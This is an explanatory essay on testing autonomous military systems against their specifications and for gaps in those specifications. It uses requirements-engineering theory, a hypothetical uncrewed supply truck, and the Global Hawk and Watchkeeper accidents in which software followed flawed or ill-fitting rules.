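# Testing autonomous defence software against its specification and for behaviour the specification leaves out

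## What a specification says and what testing checks

Autonomous defence software lets a military vehicle, vessel, aircraft or weapon carry out a task without a person constantly steering it. A government normally buys such software against a specification, a document that sets out what the system must do. A contractor builds the system, and testers check it against the specification. A system can pass these tests and still fail in the field, because the specification relies on assumptions about terrain, weather, enemies and users that nobody wrote down or tested.

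Suppose an army orders an uncrewed supply truck. Its specification contains two rules: the truck must stop for any obstacle taller than 30 cm within 20 m, and it must halt and hold if it loses its radio link for 10 seconds. The army wants the truck to deliver food, water and ammunition to a forward unit without a soldier having to drive there and without hurting anyone on the way.

### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

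The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives guidance on testing such systems while engineers are still developing them. It is mainly for independent government test teams, and more widely for program managers, test planners, engineers and analysts, but is also expected to be useful to contractors and commanders. It is not binding, and the department describes it as a snapshot of current practice, which it intends to revise often. The sponsoring office held workshops on the subject in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and once planned to publish in 2024, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page (the department now uses that name on its website).

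The Department of Defense uses "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to carry out a delegated task without external control. Artificial intelligence (AI), the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, is one means of carrying out such a task. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a machine learns from data instead of following explicitly programmed instructions.

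A drone that patrols using hand-written rules and chooses its own route around bad weather is autonomous, and the department notes that an autonomous system might contain no machine learning. A trained classifier that labels photographs for an analyst is AI, but it takes no action of its own, and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Many systems mix techniques. In the department's illustration, a driverless ground vehicle might use a learned component to interpret camera images, a rule-based one to plan its route, and a third to turn their outputs into braking and steering. Autonomy can also vary by task within one vehicle, which might drive itself on clear roads but pull over at a construction site and call a remote operator.

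Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) found no universal definition of autonomy when they reviewed 45 papers, ran a focus group and interviewed practitioners for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*. Some interviewees reserved the word for systems that change their own behaviour in ways nobody programmed. Others accepted rule-based systems, and a common view in the interviews and the focus group was that pure software, such as a share-trading program, could qualify. The Pentagon's guidebook allows rule-based systems if the rules are "complex", but requires physical action. "Complex" is vague, but defining autonomy by delegation suits testers well enough, since much of their difficulty comes from the missing operator and would remain if every line of code were hand-written.

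The distinction also affects what testers measure. For an AI component, they mostly want measures of performance, such as how often a classifier gives the right label. For an autonomous system, they want measures of effectiveness, which concern the mission, such as whether the supplies arrived. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI testing.

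### From need to specification

A need is what users want to be true in the world when they use the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement is a written statement of something the system must achieve, such as "deliver supplies without striking people". A specification is a written description of how the system must behave at its boundary, where it meets the world. The contractor builds the system to the specification, and the customer uses it to decide whether to accept the system. The truck's two rules are a specification. Programmers turn them into code, and testers turn them into tests. For example, testers put a 35 cm box on the track, send the truck towards it, and see whether it stops.

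Usage in the field is looser than this. Berry (2004), in lecture slides on requirements engineering, quotes a definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, under which a "requirement" can be a condition that a user needs or one that a contract imposes. Because the word covers both, a contractor can truthfully claim to have met the requirements while users still lack what they needed.

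Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, uses a password lock to explain why a specification stops at the boundary. The lock can detect that someone has typed a valid password, but not whether that person is entitled to use it. Although the building's owner cares about entitlement, the lock's specification can only mention passwords, because nobody can sensibly specify a response to something the machine cannot sense. To get from passwords to entitlement, the engineer has to assume that authorised staff remember their passwords and keep them to themselves.

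Claims of this kind are domain assumptions. They concern the world, the users or other systems, and must hold for a system that conforms to its specification to meet the need. Easterbrook calls them "domain properties". He takes the underlying distinctions from the software theorist Michael Jackson, who developed them with the computer scientist Pamela Zave in a 1997 paper. According to Zave, requirements concern only the environment.

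The truck's specification also depends on domain assumptions, such as that anything the truck must not hit is taller than 30 cm. The software receives only range readings, so its programmers must also assume that the sensor reports the height of a 35 cm rock correctly. An assumption can hold in one setting and fail in another. Easterbrook's lock, for example, works in an office but fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Engineers therefore state an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to be used. For the truck, this might be graded roads in daylight.

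A specification also leaves a great deal of behaviour unspecified, meaning neither required nor forbidden. The truck must hold when it loses its link, but neither rule covers what it does when the link comes back. Driving off at once, waiting for an order and returning to base would all conform.

The truck can have two kinds of fault. If it meets a 35 cm rock and keeps rolling, it has a bug, meaning that its behaviour differs from the specification. If the link returns while a soldier is unloading the truck, and it drives off with him half inside, the programmers have still followed the specification. This fault is a design omission, a gap in the specification or design that lets a conforming system fail to do what the army needs.

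### Checking the document and checking the need

Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification and the system serve the need. Easterbrook divides each activity into two questions. The verification questions are whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether the specification would satisfy the requirements if the domain assumptions held. The validation questions are whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood all the relevant domain assumptions.

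If a specification is precise enough, whether the program satisfies it is an objective matter, and a computer can do much of the checking. In Easterbrook's view, validation always involves judgement, because two competent people may disagree about what is true of the world. Anyone can measure a 35 cm box and see whether the truck stops for it. But whether 30 cm was the right height depends on what lies on the roads where the army will send the truck, and a logistics officer and an infantry sergeant may disagree. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, likewise reports that checking requirements for consistency, completeness and feasibility depends heavily on knowledge of the domain.

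The Department of Defense uses the same two terms. The glossary in its guidebook defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation as assessing it against the sponsor's operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable". The entry for "test and evaluation" mentions only comparison with requirements and specifications. On its own, that entry would exclude validation from testing, but the rest of the guidebook treats validation as part of it.

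Military testing also divides by stage. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check requirements. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it can do its mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

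It is tempting to equate developmental test with verification and operational test with validation, but the fit is poor. Under a 2020 Pentagon instruction that the guidebook cites, developmental testers start work while others are still writing the requirements, so that they can object to anything nobody could measure, test or achieve. A tester who asks at that stage why the rule says 30 cm is already validating. The Department of Defense concedes that for traditional systems this early involvement "has often been minimal", and argues that autonomous systems need it far more, because engineers have to design the means of testing into the system. (DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the 2020 instruction as superseded in December 2024.)

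### Two kinds of testing and one budget

Conformance testing checks whether the system meets its specification. For the truck's obstacle rule, testers might use a 35 cm box at four distances and three speeds, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 120 runs. The army and the contractor can agree on this plan before testing starts. Either side can repeat a disputed run, and the contract can make payment conditional on the result. The specification also gives testers a ready-made test oracle, which is whatever they use to judge whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong.

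Discovery testing is meant to find behaviour or conditions that the specification does not mention. It has no natural end, because a team that has searched for a month and found nothing cannot tell whether the truck is sound or whether they searched in the wrong places. The Department of Defense makes the same point about safety, where showing that a hazard exists is far easier than showing that none does. Discovery testing also has no ready pass mark. When the truck does something strange that no rule covers, somebody has to judge it against what the truck is needed for, and people can dispute that judgement in a way they cannot dispute a measurement.

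The department lists ten weather-related factors that may affect an autonomous system, including temperature, precipitation and sun angle. With only five settings for each, weather alone yields 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A single truck running continuously, at ten minutes per run, would need about 186 years to test them all. Terrain, traffic, enemy action and friendly forces multiply the number further, and the department thinks the total "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions". Many of these combinations will make no difference to the truck, and nobody proposes to run them all, so testers have to choose a sample and justify their choice.

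Both kinds of testing draw on the same range days, instruments, staff and funds. A programme manager who is short of time has reason to protect the 120 runs, because acceptance and payment depend on them, and to cut back the open-ended search. For weapons, the manager cannot drop the search entirely, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which the guidebook reproduces, requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive would not apply to an unarmed supply truck, although the department recommends the same principles for every autonomous system.

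### What the operator used to supply

Specifications had gaps long before autonomous software, and people filled them. A soldier driving the truck under the same two rules would also stop for a mine on the road, even though nobody would have thought to order it. Software that contains only the two rules would not stop, because the mine is well under 30 cm tall.

The Department of Defense traces part of the trouble to the concept of operations, the document that describes how forces will use a system. Its writers have traditionally left out many assumptions because human readers could infer them. For an autonomous system, somebody has to make those assumptions explicit. The department gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. A human assistant would need only one sentence of instruction, but systems engineers have difficulty writing the requirement.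 They may write that the arm shall not contact objects and that the arm shall grasp the tool, which is a contradiction because the tool is an object. They may attach a list of objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they may remove the detailed behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer too little to work from.

Operators also notice when information looks wrong. The department warns that an autonomous system may lack this "sanity check", and that years of training in how to avoid accidents are hard to turn into code. It concludes that removing the operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The truck's testers have to think beforehand of situations the rules leave out, such as the mine, that a driver could handle on the spot.

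Human operators are an imperfect safeguard. The department notes that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even with highly trained crews. Putting a human supervisor over the machine only partly restores the check. The department gives the example of missile defence, where the supervisor may have too little time to respond to an incoming munition or may trust the system blindly.

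## Why a system that meets its specification can still fail

The truck's two rules concern range readings, brakes and a radio link, but the army cares whether the supplies arrive and whether anyone gets hurt. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has an exact account of how the rules should bring about what the army wants and where a system that follows them can still fail.

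### The argument from specification to requirement

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, put the relation into a short formula. Let W stand for the domain assumptions (W for "world"; Jackson himself writes E, for "environment"), S for the specification and R for the requirement. Engineers then have to show that

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S without further knowledge of the world. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach students a version of this formula as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

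Jackson's main example is a lift. The requirement is that the car comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. The software can only control the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification tells it to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. Jackson assumes that the sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A car that trips the sensor at 8.25 inches below the floor therefore halts 0.25 inches below it, and the passenger steps out. If a worn brake lets the car travel 14 inches instead, the car halts 5.75 inches above the floor, even though the software has done everything in its specification.

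In a bench test with simulated sensor signals, that software would have passed both before and after the brake wore out. When W is false, the deduction no longer supports R. The requirement may still hold by luck, but a pass against S gives no reason to expect it. Tests on a real track do provide some evidence about R, but only in conditions the testers have arranged, such as firm ground and a box 35 cm tall.

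What counts as an assumption depends on where the engineers draw the system's boundary. In Jackson's strict form, a specification may only require the machine to cause or prevent something it controls, under conditions it can sense. For the truck's software, the obstacle rule becomes a requirement to command full braking whenever the range sensor reports an object taller than 30 cm within 20 m. The engineers then have to assume that the brakes and the ground will let the truck stop. The army could instead draw the boundary around the whole vehicle, which would make weak brakes a bug, but the mud under the wheels would still be outside the system. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, notes that engineers may count sensors and actuators as part of the machine at first and narrow it to the software later.

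### Four ways for the argument to break

The truck's second rule, to halt and hold after 10 seconds without a radio link, relies on the assumption that a stationary truck is safe. On a graded road it usually is. But suppose the route crosses a river at a ford where high banks block the signal. The truck loses its link and the software halts it in midstream, exactly as its rule requires. The truck stays there as the water rises, because the link does not return while it is in a dead spot. Low ground causes both the lost signal and the water, so anyone who estimated the two risks separately would greatly underestimate the chance of both occurring together.

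Van Lamsweerde gives a similar case involving a car. The designers want the handbrake to release itself when the driver wants to move off. Software cannot detect what the driver wants, so they reason that a driver who wants to move off will press the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and they specify that the handbrake releases when the engine speed rises. But the air conditioner, which had seemed irrelevant to the handbrake, also raises the engine speed on a hot day, so the handbrake releases while the car is parked.

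Some assumptions are about people, and the software cannot enforce them. Van Lamsweerde calls these "expectations" and says they may need their own procedures, such as instructions for users. People's behaviour can also change once the system is in use. Jackson says W has to describe the world as it will be with the system in operation, and that traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, raise the possibility that people will take more liberties with autonomous vehicles than with human drivers. If local drivers learn that the supply truck always stops, they may start cutting in front of it, and an assumption about following distances that was true at acceptance would become false.

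The system can also fail the army when W is true and the deduction is sound, because R may leave out part of what the army needs. Suppose the written requirement is to deliver the supplies without striking people. The truck stops for every clump of tall grass, drives around it, and brings the forward unit its water two days late. It has met the requirement, which contained no deadline. The deduction cannot reveal this omission because it shows only that R is met. Finding the omission takes someone who knows how much water a unit drinks in two days.

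The specification may contain a loophole or a conflict. If the radio link repeatedly drops for nine seconds and returns for one, the ten-second timer never runs out, so the truck may drive for an hour despite being out of contact for 54 minutes of it. A conflict would arise if the army added a rule that the truck must clear the road within a minute when an ambulance comes up behind it. If the link had just failed, one rule would require the truck to hold and the other would require it to move, and no program could obey both. A conflict also undermines the formula, because R, like any other statement, follows from contradictory premises in standard logic. Van Lamsweerde's version therefore adds the condition that all the statements are consistent with one another.

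Finally, the truck may do something harmful that the specification permits. Suppose the contractor builds it on a commercial chassis that flashes its hazard lights after any sudden halt. Neither rule mentions lights, so the flashing conforms to the specification. At night near the front, it shows the enemy where the truck is. The deduction should have held for every machine that satisfies S, including one with flashing lights, but the engineers were picturing a truck that did only what they had asked.

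### NASA's Overarching Properties

Aviation specialists arrived at a similar division while looking for a simpler basis for approving aircraft equipment. A workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2015 led to three "Overarching Properties", which together are meant to be sufficient for approval. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them in a NASA memorandum that is not official guidance.

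The working group avoided words such as "requirement" and "validation", because readers tend to ignore a written definition of a term they think they know. It starts instead from the "desired behavior", meaning the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from regulations and from the safety assessment. The "defined intended behavior" is the record of these, typically a set of requirements. The properties are then:

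- Intent: the record is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact, which means that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

Holloway notes that a product with errors in its requirements would lack Intent but might still have Correctness. He adds that the aviation industry considers equipment to have failed if it does not do what people intended, even if the mistake was in recording that intention. If the truck's written rules are the record of what people intended, the failures above can be classified as follows.

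| Failure | On the truck | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | Halts in the ford | Intent |
| Requirement misses part of the need | Brings water two days late | Intent |
| Loophole | Drives on with the link down for 54 minutes in the hour | Intent |
| Conflict | Must hold and must clear the road | Intent, and no implementation can have Correctness |
| Harmful extra behaviour | Flashes its hazard lights | Innocuity |

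A false assumption can instead cause a system to fail Correctness. If the record requires the truck to stop within 20 m and lists mud among the operating conditions, a truck that slides 30 m on mud fails Correctness. Whether a system meets Correctness therefore depends on which conditions count as foreseeable. The definition covers "all known normal and abnormal conditions", and Holloway warns against both dismissing whatever seems improbable and expecting engineers to consider everything imaginable. He thinks history shows that underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger.

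The late water is harder to classify than the table suggests, because Intent concerns whether the record matches what stakeholders express. If an officer asked for delivery by nightfall and the writer dropped it, Intent fails, but if no one thought to mention a time, the record may include everything anyone expressed. The framework deals with this by assuming that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and an applicant has to state that assumption but not justify it. This leaves out much of the problem for autonomous defence systems, because a human driver would have filled in the needs no one voiced.

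Innocuity covers the hazard lights only if the safety assessment treats being seen by the enemy as a hazard. The aviation text defines failure conditions by their effect on an aircraft and its occupants. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, argue that other industries can adapt such passages fairly easily. They compare Innocuity with SOTIF, a car-industry standard on harm from systems that work as designed, and list trials on drones, software tools and a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery. For the battery monitor, assessors established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Holloway concedes that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient.

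### Why autonomy makes requirements harder to write

The Department of Defense considers requirements for hardware, power and communications manageable, but says requirements for autonomous behaviour often are not. An autonomous system decides what to do, so complete requirements would have to set out its available actions and the circumstances in which each is right or wrong. For a vehicle, halting is right when a child runs into the road, wrong while fording a river, and debatable under mortar fire. The department calls it "effectively impossible" for the people who write the requirements to know all these circumstances in advance.

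One response is to limit the operating conditions until the rules are accurate. Keeping the truck to dry, graded roads in daylight would remove most of its difficulties, but it would also remove much of the truck's value to a forward unit. The department warns that even in a simplified environment, it may not be possible to write an adequate specification.

The department's robot-arm example contains a contradiction and an incomplete list. The department attributes both to systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy but specify so much detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. Cutting the detail leaves the designer too little to work from. For the truck, the two extremes would be a 200-page catalogue of obstacles and the sentence "the truck shall drive safely". A tester could check every line of the catalogue without learning what the truck does about an object missing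 from it, and would have nothing definite to check in the sentence.

Components also depend on assumptions about each other. In the department's example, a navigation algorithm may need more detail about the surroundings than the perception algorithm can supply. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, describe a reasoning module that draws wrong conclusions from a perception module's picture of the world, even though both may meet their original specifications. Engineers then have to experiment to find out which module to change.

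Tate and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, also discuss requirements that something must never happen. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether the weapon will explode in the user's face, but not whether someone will fire it at friendly troops, because armies manage that risk by screening and training soldiers. The designers of an autonomous system have to prevent many such outcomes themselves, so the requirements have to include them. These requirements are also much harder to test. A marksman can prove he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it, but no single demonstration proves that a machine will never shoot a civilian.

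Harel and colleagues believe that current specification languages cannot describe many of the conditions engineers can imagine, and that even where they can, it is often unclear what the machine should do. They ask whether a valet-parking robot, a fairly modest machine, would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath one, and what it would do next. They expect many of these difficulties to remain even if engineers used no machine learning.

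### Better writing and formal proof

A sceptical engineer could reply that all these trucks simply had bad specifications, and that each flaw could be fixed in one sentence. The specifications should have forbidden halting in water, set a deadline, counted lost contact over a whole minute and banned the lights.

Jackson gives this view considerable support. He argues that closer attention to what requirement statements mean would bring significant improvements, and he proposes that engineers write a "designation" for every basic term, which is a rule for recognising the thing in the world. "Mother" might become "genetic mother", which excludes stepmothers. He attributes part of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to a missing designation. A panel light was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was reaching the valve's electromagnet. An engineer who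 had to write down how to recognise an "obstacle" would soon ask whether tall grass or a wounded man lying flat counts as one. This method works well for loopholes and conflicts, because a careful reader can often find them in the document.

But the one-sentence repairs were easy only because the failures had already shown which sentences to write. Jackson holds that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A rule against halting in water would keep the truck moving through a puddle when it ought to stop, and would not prevent it from halting on a railway crossing. His recognition rules are also imperfect, and he asks only that they be good enough for the world the system will work in during its lifetime.

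A better-written specification also cannot make a machine sense more than its equipment allows. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is easy to formalise, but no software could satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot tell one passenger from another. Similarly, a truck whose only sensor measures range and height could not meet a requirement to stop for mines. Writing down an assumption about people does not ensure that it holds, either. A specification may state clearly that soldiers will stand clear while the truck restarts, but a tired soldier may still be leaning into the cargo bed.

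A specification can be complete for stated requirements and assumptions without being complete for what users need. Zave says the framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, her 1997 paper with Jackson, makes it possible to state exactly when requirements engineering is finished. By the formula, S is complete for a given R and W when R follows from S and W, and engineers can sometimes achieve that. Completeness for the need would also require a guarantee that R leaves out nothing the users want and that W is true wherever they take the truck. Harel and colleagues hope to narrow the gap with richer shared vocabularies for describing the world, but they want these to be extensible so that developers can add what they find missing. The sceptical engineer is right that better writing could have prevented any one of the truck's failures, but that does not mean a good enough writer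 could have prevented them all.

Formal methods replace prose with mathematics, and the Department of Defense lists formal verification among the practices that can help with requirements. A simple calculation for the truck shows what a proof adds. If the truck travels at speed v, its brakes take time t to respond, and it then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

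Suppose the truck never exceeds 10 m/s, the brakes respond within 0.5 seconds, and the truck then slows by at least 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is at most 5 + 10 = 15 m at top speed, and shorter at any lower speed. This calculation covers every speed in the range, not just the three that tests would have sampled. Engineers can use similar methods to prove that a program issues the braking command in every state their model allows, or that no two rules conflict. Such proofs give much stronger results than any number of test runs could.

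On wet clay the same truck might slow by only 2 m/s every second. Its stopping distance from top speed would then be 5 + 25 = 30 m, and it would reach a soldier standing 20 m ahead at about 6 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false on clay. Van Lamsweerde warns that fatal errors can come from wrong assumptions in correct derivations, and cites an Airbus A320's landing in the rain at Warsaw, where the braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft was moving. Jackson says more generally that a claim to have met the requirement can be no more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the world.

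The engineers could have the truck estimate its grip and slow down on clay. The proof would still depend on an assumption, but the assumption that the estimate is right may hold more often. A proof has an advantage over prose because its author must state the premises it needs. To prove that the truck stops within 20 m, the author must state a minimum braking rate, which a tester can check by measuring the truck's braking on wet clay.

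## Accidents in which the software followed its instructions

Real military systems have failed in much the same way as the imaginary supply truck. Between 1999 and 2015, the United States and Britain lost several aircraft, and three aircrew died, in accidents where software followed its rules in conditions the rules did not fit. In the formula W, S ⊢ R, W was false in each accident. Investigators also found broken equipment and human mistakes, so some of these cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

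### Global Hawk and the signal from Nevada

Global Hawk is a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that can cruise at about 60,000 ft for 32 hours, following a route that planners load beforehand. In the late 1990s its manufacturer, Ryan, was testing the first ones at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Each carried a flight-termination system, which let staff on the ground end a flight by radio if the aircraft got out of control. The system was designed to end the flight whenever it received the termination code.

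On 29 March 1999 the second Global Hawk was flying over China Lake, a naval weapons station inside the area that Edwards controlled. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, who did not know a Global Hawk was in the air, tested their termination transmitter while preparing their own range for later flights of the aircraft. The Global Hawk received the code and "responded exactly as designed", as Drezner and Leonard put it in *Innovative Development* (2002). The crash cost $45 million and destroyed the programme's only complete set of sensors. Drezner and Leonard studied the programme for RAND, a US research organisation, because Congress had required an independent observer, and they report the findings of the Air Force's accident boards at second hand.

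The system's designers assumed that a termination code reaching the aircraft would come from the people in charge of its flight. Air Force procedures supported this assumption only within a single training area. According to the magazine Flight International, ranges did not have to coordinate their frequencies with ranges in other areas, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas.

This arrangement was less risky for lower-flying aircraft because the curve of the earth blocks distant transmitters. Ignoring mountains, an aircraft at a height of h metres can receive a ground transmitter up to about 4.1√h kilometres away. The range is roughly 225 km at 10,000 ft and 555 km at 60,000 ft, so the higher aircraft can receive transmitters from an area about six times as large. A pilot would probably have questioned an order to abandon a healthy aircraft, but, as Drezner and Leonard also point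 out, nobody on board or on the ground could disregard the command.

The investigators blamed poor coordination between the two ranges, and the Air Force changed its procedures. People in the programme disagreed about who was at fault. Ryan had abandoned a flight on the Friday and decided to repeat it on the Monday. According to the incident report, the company did not follow the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants said that Ryan had told the right office at Edwards, but that its usual frequency coordinator was on leave that day. Even if Ryan had notified Edwards correctly, Nellis might not have been told, because no rule required the two ranges to coordinate daily.

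A conformance test of the termination system would send the code and check that the aircraft responds. Such a test could not have exposed the assumption, because the aircraft responded correctly. In a more useful test, testers would have disconnected the termination mechanism, flown the aircraft at its cruising height while neighbouring ranges transmitted, and recorded which signals it received. Before the flight, a desk study could have listed every transmitter within line of sight of 60,000 ft that could send the code, and identified who controlled each one.

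Making the aircraft wait for confirmation before terminating its flight would not have fully solved the problem, because such a system may fail to stop an aircraft that really is out of control. Giving each range its own code would avoid that risk. Colonel Craig McPherson, who directed the Global Hawk project, said that the termination method had since changed to prevent a repeat, but Flight International's report gives no details.

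### Global Hawk's 155-knot taxi

The third Global Hawk had its accident on the ground at Edwards on 6 December 1999. During a military exercise, the crew ordered it home early because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. This switched it to a contingency plan, a set of instructions stored in advance. Because of heavy air traffic, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. The aircraft landed normally and came to a full stop. It then accelerated, turned right as it would after take-off, and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* gives the commanded taxi speed as 155 knots, or about 290 km/h.

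The aircraft's rule was to carry out the loaded plan. This rule worked only if every plan, including those for rare contingencies, contained only sensible commands. Drezner and Leonard call the accident a mission-planning failure because nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency.

Aviation Week reported that the Air Force had blamed the accident on a mistaken command. Liang's *Air Force* (2000), an article for the news service Inside Defense, called it a "software glitch". Both reports were based on the same Air Force announcement, and both descriptions can be correct. If planning software on the ground produced the speed, that software may have been faulty, even though the software on the aircraft did what the plan required. Whether "the software" failed therefore depends on whether the term includes the planning tools.

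Drezner and Leonard trace the missed error to workload and money. Planning a mission took weeks or months. The Air Force's planning system was not meant for flights with hundreds of waypoints, and test staff were working on five or more missions at any time. The Air Force squadron that helped with the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown. The contractors had known when they bid that a planning system fit for sustained use would cost much more. But the programme's aim was to show that Global Hawk was useful to the military, and its loose definition of "useful" did not cover how quickly staff could prepare flights. The programme therefore left the planning system as it was, and this early decision later contributed to the accident.

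The accident collapsed the nose gear, damaged the sensors and stopped flight testing for about three months. Because the March crash had already destroyed the only other camera of its type, the exercises produced no representative optical or infrared pictures. The Air Force Flight Test Center also took over responsibility for testing from Ryan.

A tester who loaded a plan and checked that the aircraft followed it would have recorded a pass even at 155 knots. The staff could have found the mistake by running every contingency plan in a simulator until the aircraft parked, but with long routes and several contingencies for each part, they did not have time. They could also have deliberately loaded an absurd taxi speed to see whether anything in the planning system or on the aircraft rejected it. That test needs only one bad plan, and it would have shown that nothing checked the speed against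 the phase of flight. A single speed limit for all ground movement would have been the wrong remedy, because the aircraft has to exceed normal taxi speeds on the runway to take off.

### Watchkeeper's landing logic

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of nearly 11 m. Thales UK led its development, and Elbit Systems supplied the air vehicle. On 2 November 2015, Watchkeeper WK006 dived into a runway at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire while landing itself. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) gives an unusually clear account of the crash because the inquiry panel compared extracts from the software's functional requirements with data recorded on the aircraft.

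After Watchkeeper touches down, it moves its tail surfaces to press its nose wheel onto the runway, which lets it steer. In the air the same movement puts it into a dive. The software therefore has to establish whether the aircraft has landed. A prototype had a switch on the main landing gear that closed under the aircraft's weight. Thales removed it, partly because such switches had sometimes failed on an earlier drone, and partly because the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips where they would be more likely to break. The software instead inferred a landing from other instruments:

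1. The aircraft had to have passed the connect point, the last waypoint before the landing approach.
2. A laser altimeter reading of less than 1 m, lasting for a tenth of a second, opened a short period in which the software looked for a touchdown.
3. During that period, the software registered a touchdown if a − q stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second. Here a is a measure of upward acceleration beyond normal gravity, in metres per second squared, and q is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second.
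4. If the acceleration pointed to a bounce, the software waited for a second upward jolt before it set the aircraft's status to "on ground".
5. If the aircraft was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first low reading, the software abandoned the landing and flew another circuit.

When the wheels hit a runway, the aircraft jolts upwards, which makes a positive, and its nose drops, which makes q negative. A jolt of 4 with the nose dropping at 5 degrees per second gives 4 − (−5) = 9, which is above the threshold. But the result can also exceed the threshold in mid-air if the nose drops fast enough. If a is −4 and the nose drops at 12 degrees per second, the result is −4 − (−12) = 8. The touchdown test was therefore safe only with a separate check that the aircraft was close to the ground, which the laser altimeters were meant to provide.

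The aircraft switched on its lasers at the connect point, about 110 m up. The technical manual gave their effective range as 1 to 30 m, and the manufacturer gave a maximum of 50 m, so they were unlikely to get a true reading of the ground from that height. This caused no problem in clear air, but cloud just below the aircraft could reflect the beams and produce a reading of less than 1 m, and the designers had assumed that anything that close was the runway.

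### The third approach of WK006

WK006 took off just after 11 a.m. in fog, with visibility of 150 m. It was a training flight for two recent graduates, and the captain thought the weather was a good chance to demonstrate the aircraft's radar, which works through cloud. The fog had not cleared when the crew brought the aircraft back in the afternoon. The ground radar that helps guide landings was also out of order, so the aircraft had to land by GPS.

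Following a published procedure for low cloud, the crew switched off an automatic check for unexpected closeness to the ground. On the first approach, at 3.38 p.m., the lasers measured 0.53 m and 0.85 m at the connect point. The software checked for a touchdown, found none within the time limit and abandoned the landing. On the second approach, four minutes later, the software also registered a false touchdown as the aircraft nosed down towards its glide path, but the time limit expired and it again abandoned the landing.

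The crew then selected Master Override, which prevents the software from abandoning a landing for any reason, although the crew can still abandon it themselves.

| Time (p.m.) | Actual height | Event | Result in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:49:46 | 362 ft | Lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m in cloud | Starts looking for a touchdown |
| 3:49:47 | Between 362 and 325 ft | Aircraft noses down to join its glide path | Registers a touchdown and a bounce |
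| 3:49:49 | Between 362 and 325 ft | Time limit expires | Continues because of Master Override |
| 3:49:49.5 | 325 ft | Acceleration meets the test for the end of a bounce | Sets status to "on ground" |
| 3:50:25.5 | 136 ft | Laser readings conflict | Rejects both lasers but keeps "on ground" |
| 3:50:46 | About 23 ft | Aircraft reaches the height for levelling out | Moves the tail to press the nose down |
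| 3:50:48 | 0 ft | Aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose down | |

The aircraft descended normally for more than half a minute with its status set to "on ground". More than 20 seconds before impact, the software rejected both lasers because their readings conflicted, but it kept the "on ground" status that it had set with the help of those lasers. None of the requirements that the panel quotes called for the software to withdraw that status. The crash damaged the aircraft beyond economical repair but injured nobody.

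At the connect point, the lasers already disagreed by 60 cm. A difference of 20 cm is enough to trigger a warning, but the software did not declare a difference until the aircraft was much lower. Under the quoted requirements, with Master Override on and a laser fault declared earlier, the software would not have started looking for a touchdown until the aircraft was 20 m up.

### Whether Watchkeeper's software acted as designed

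The panel checked each step against the functional requirements and found that the data met the conditions for starting the search, registering a touchdown and a bounce, and setting the status to "on ground". The software therefore acted as designed. The panel still named "flawed" software logic as one of three causes of the crash, along with the cloud and the use of laser height at the connect point. The flaw was in the requirements that the programmers had followed.

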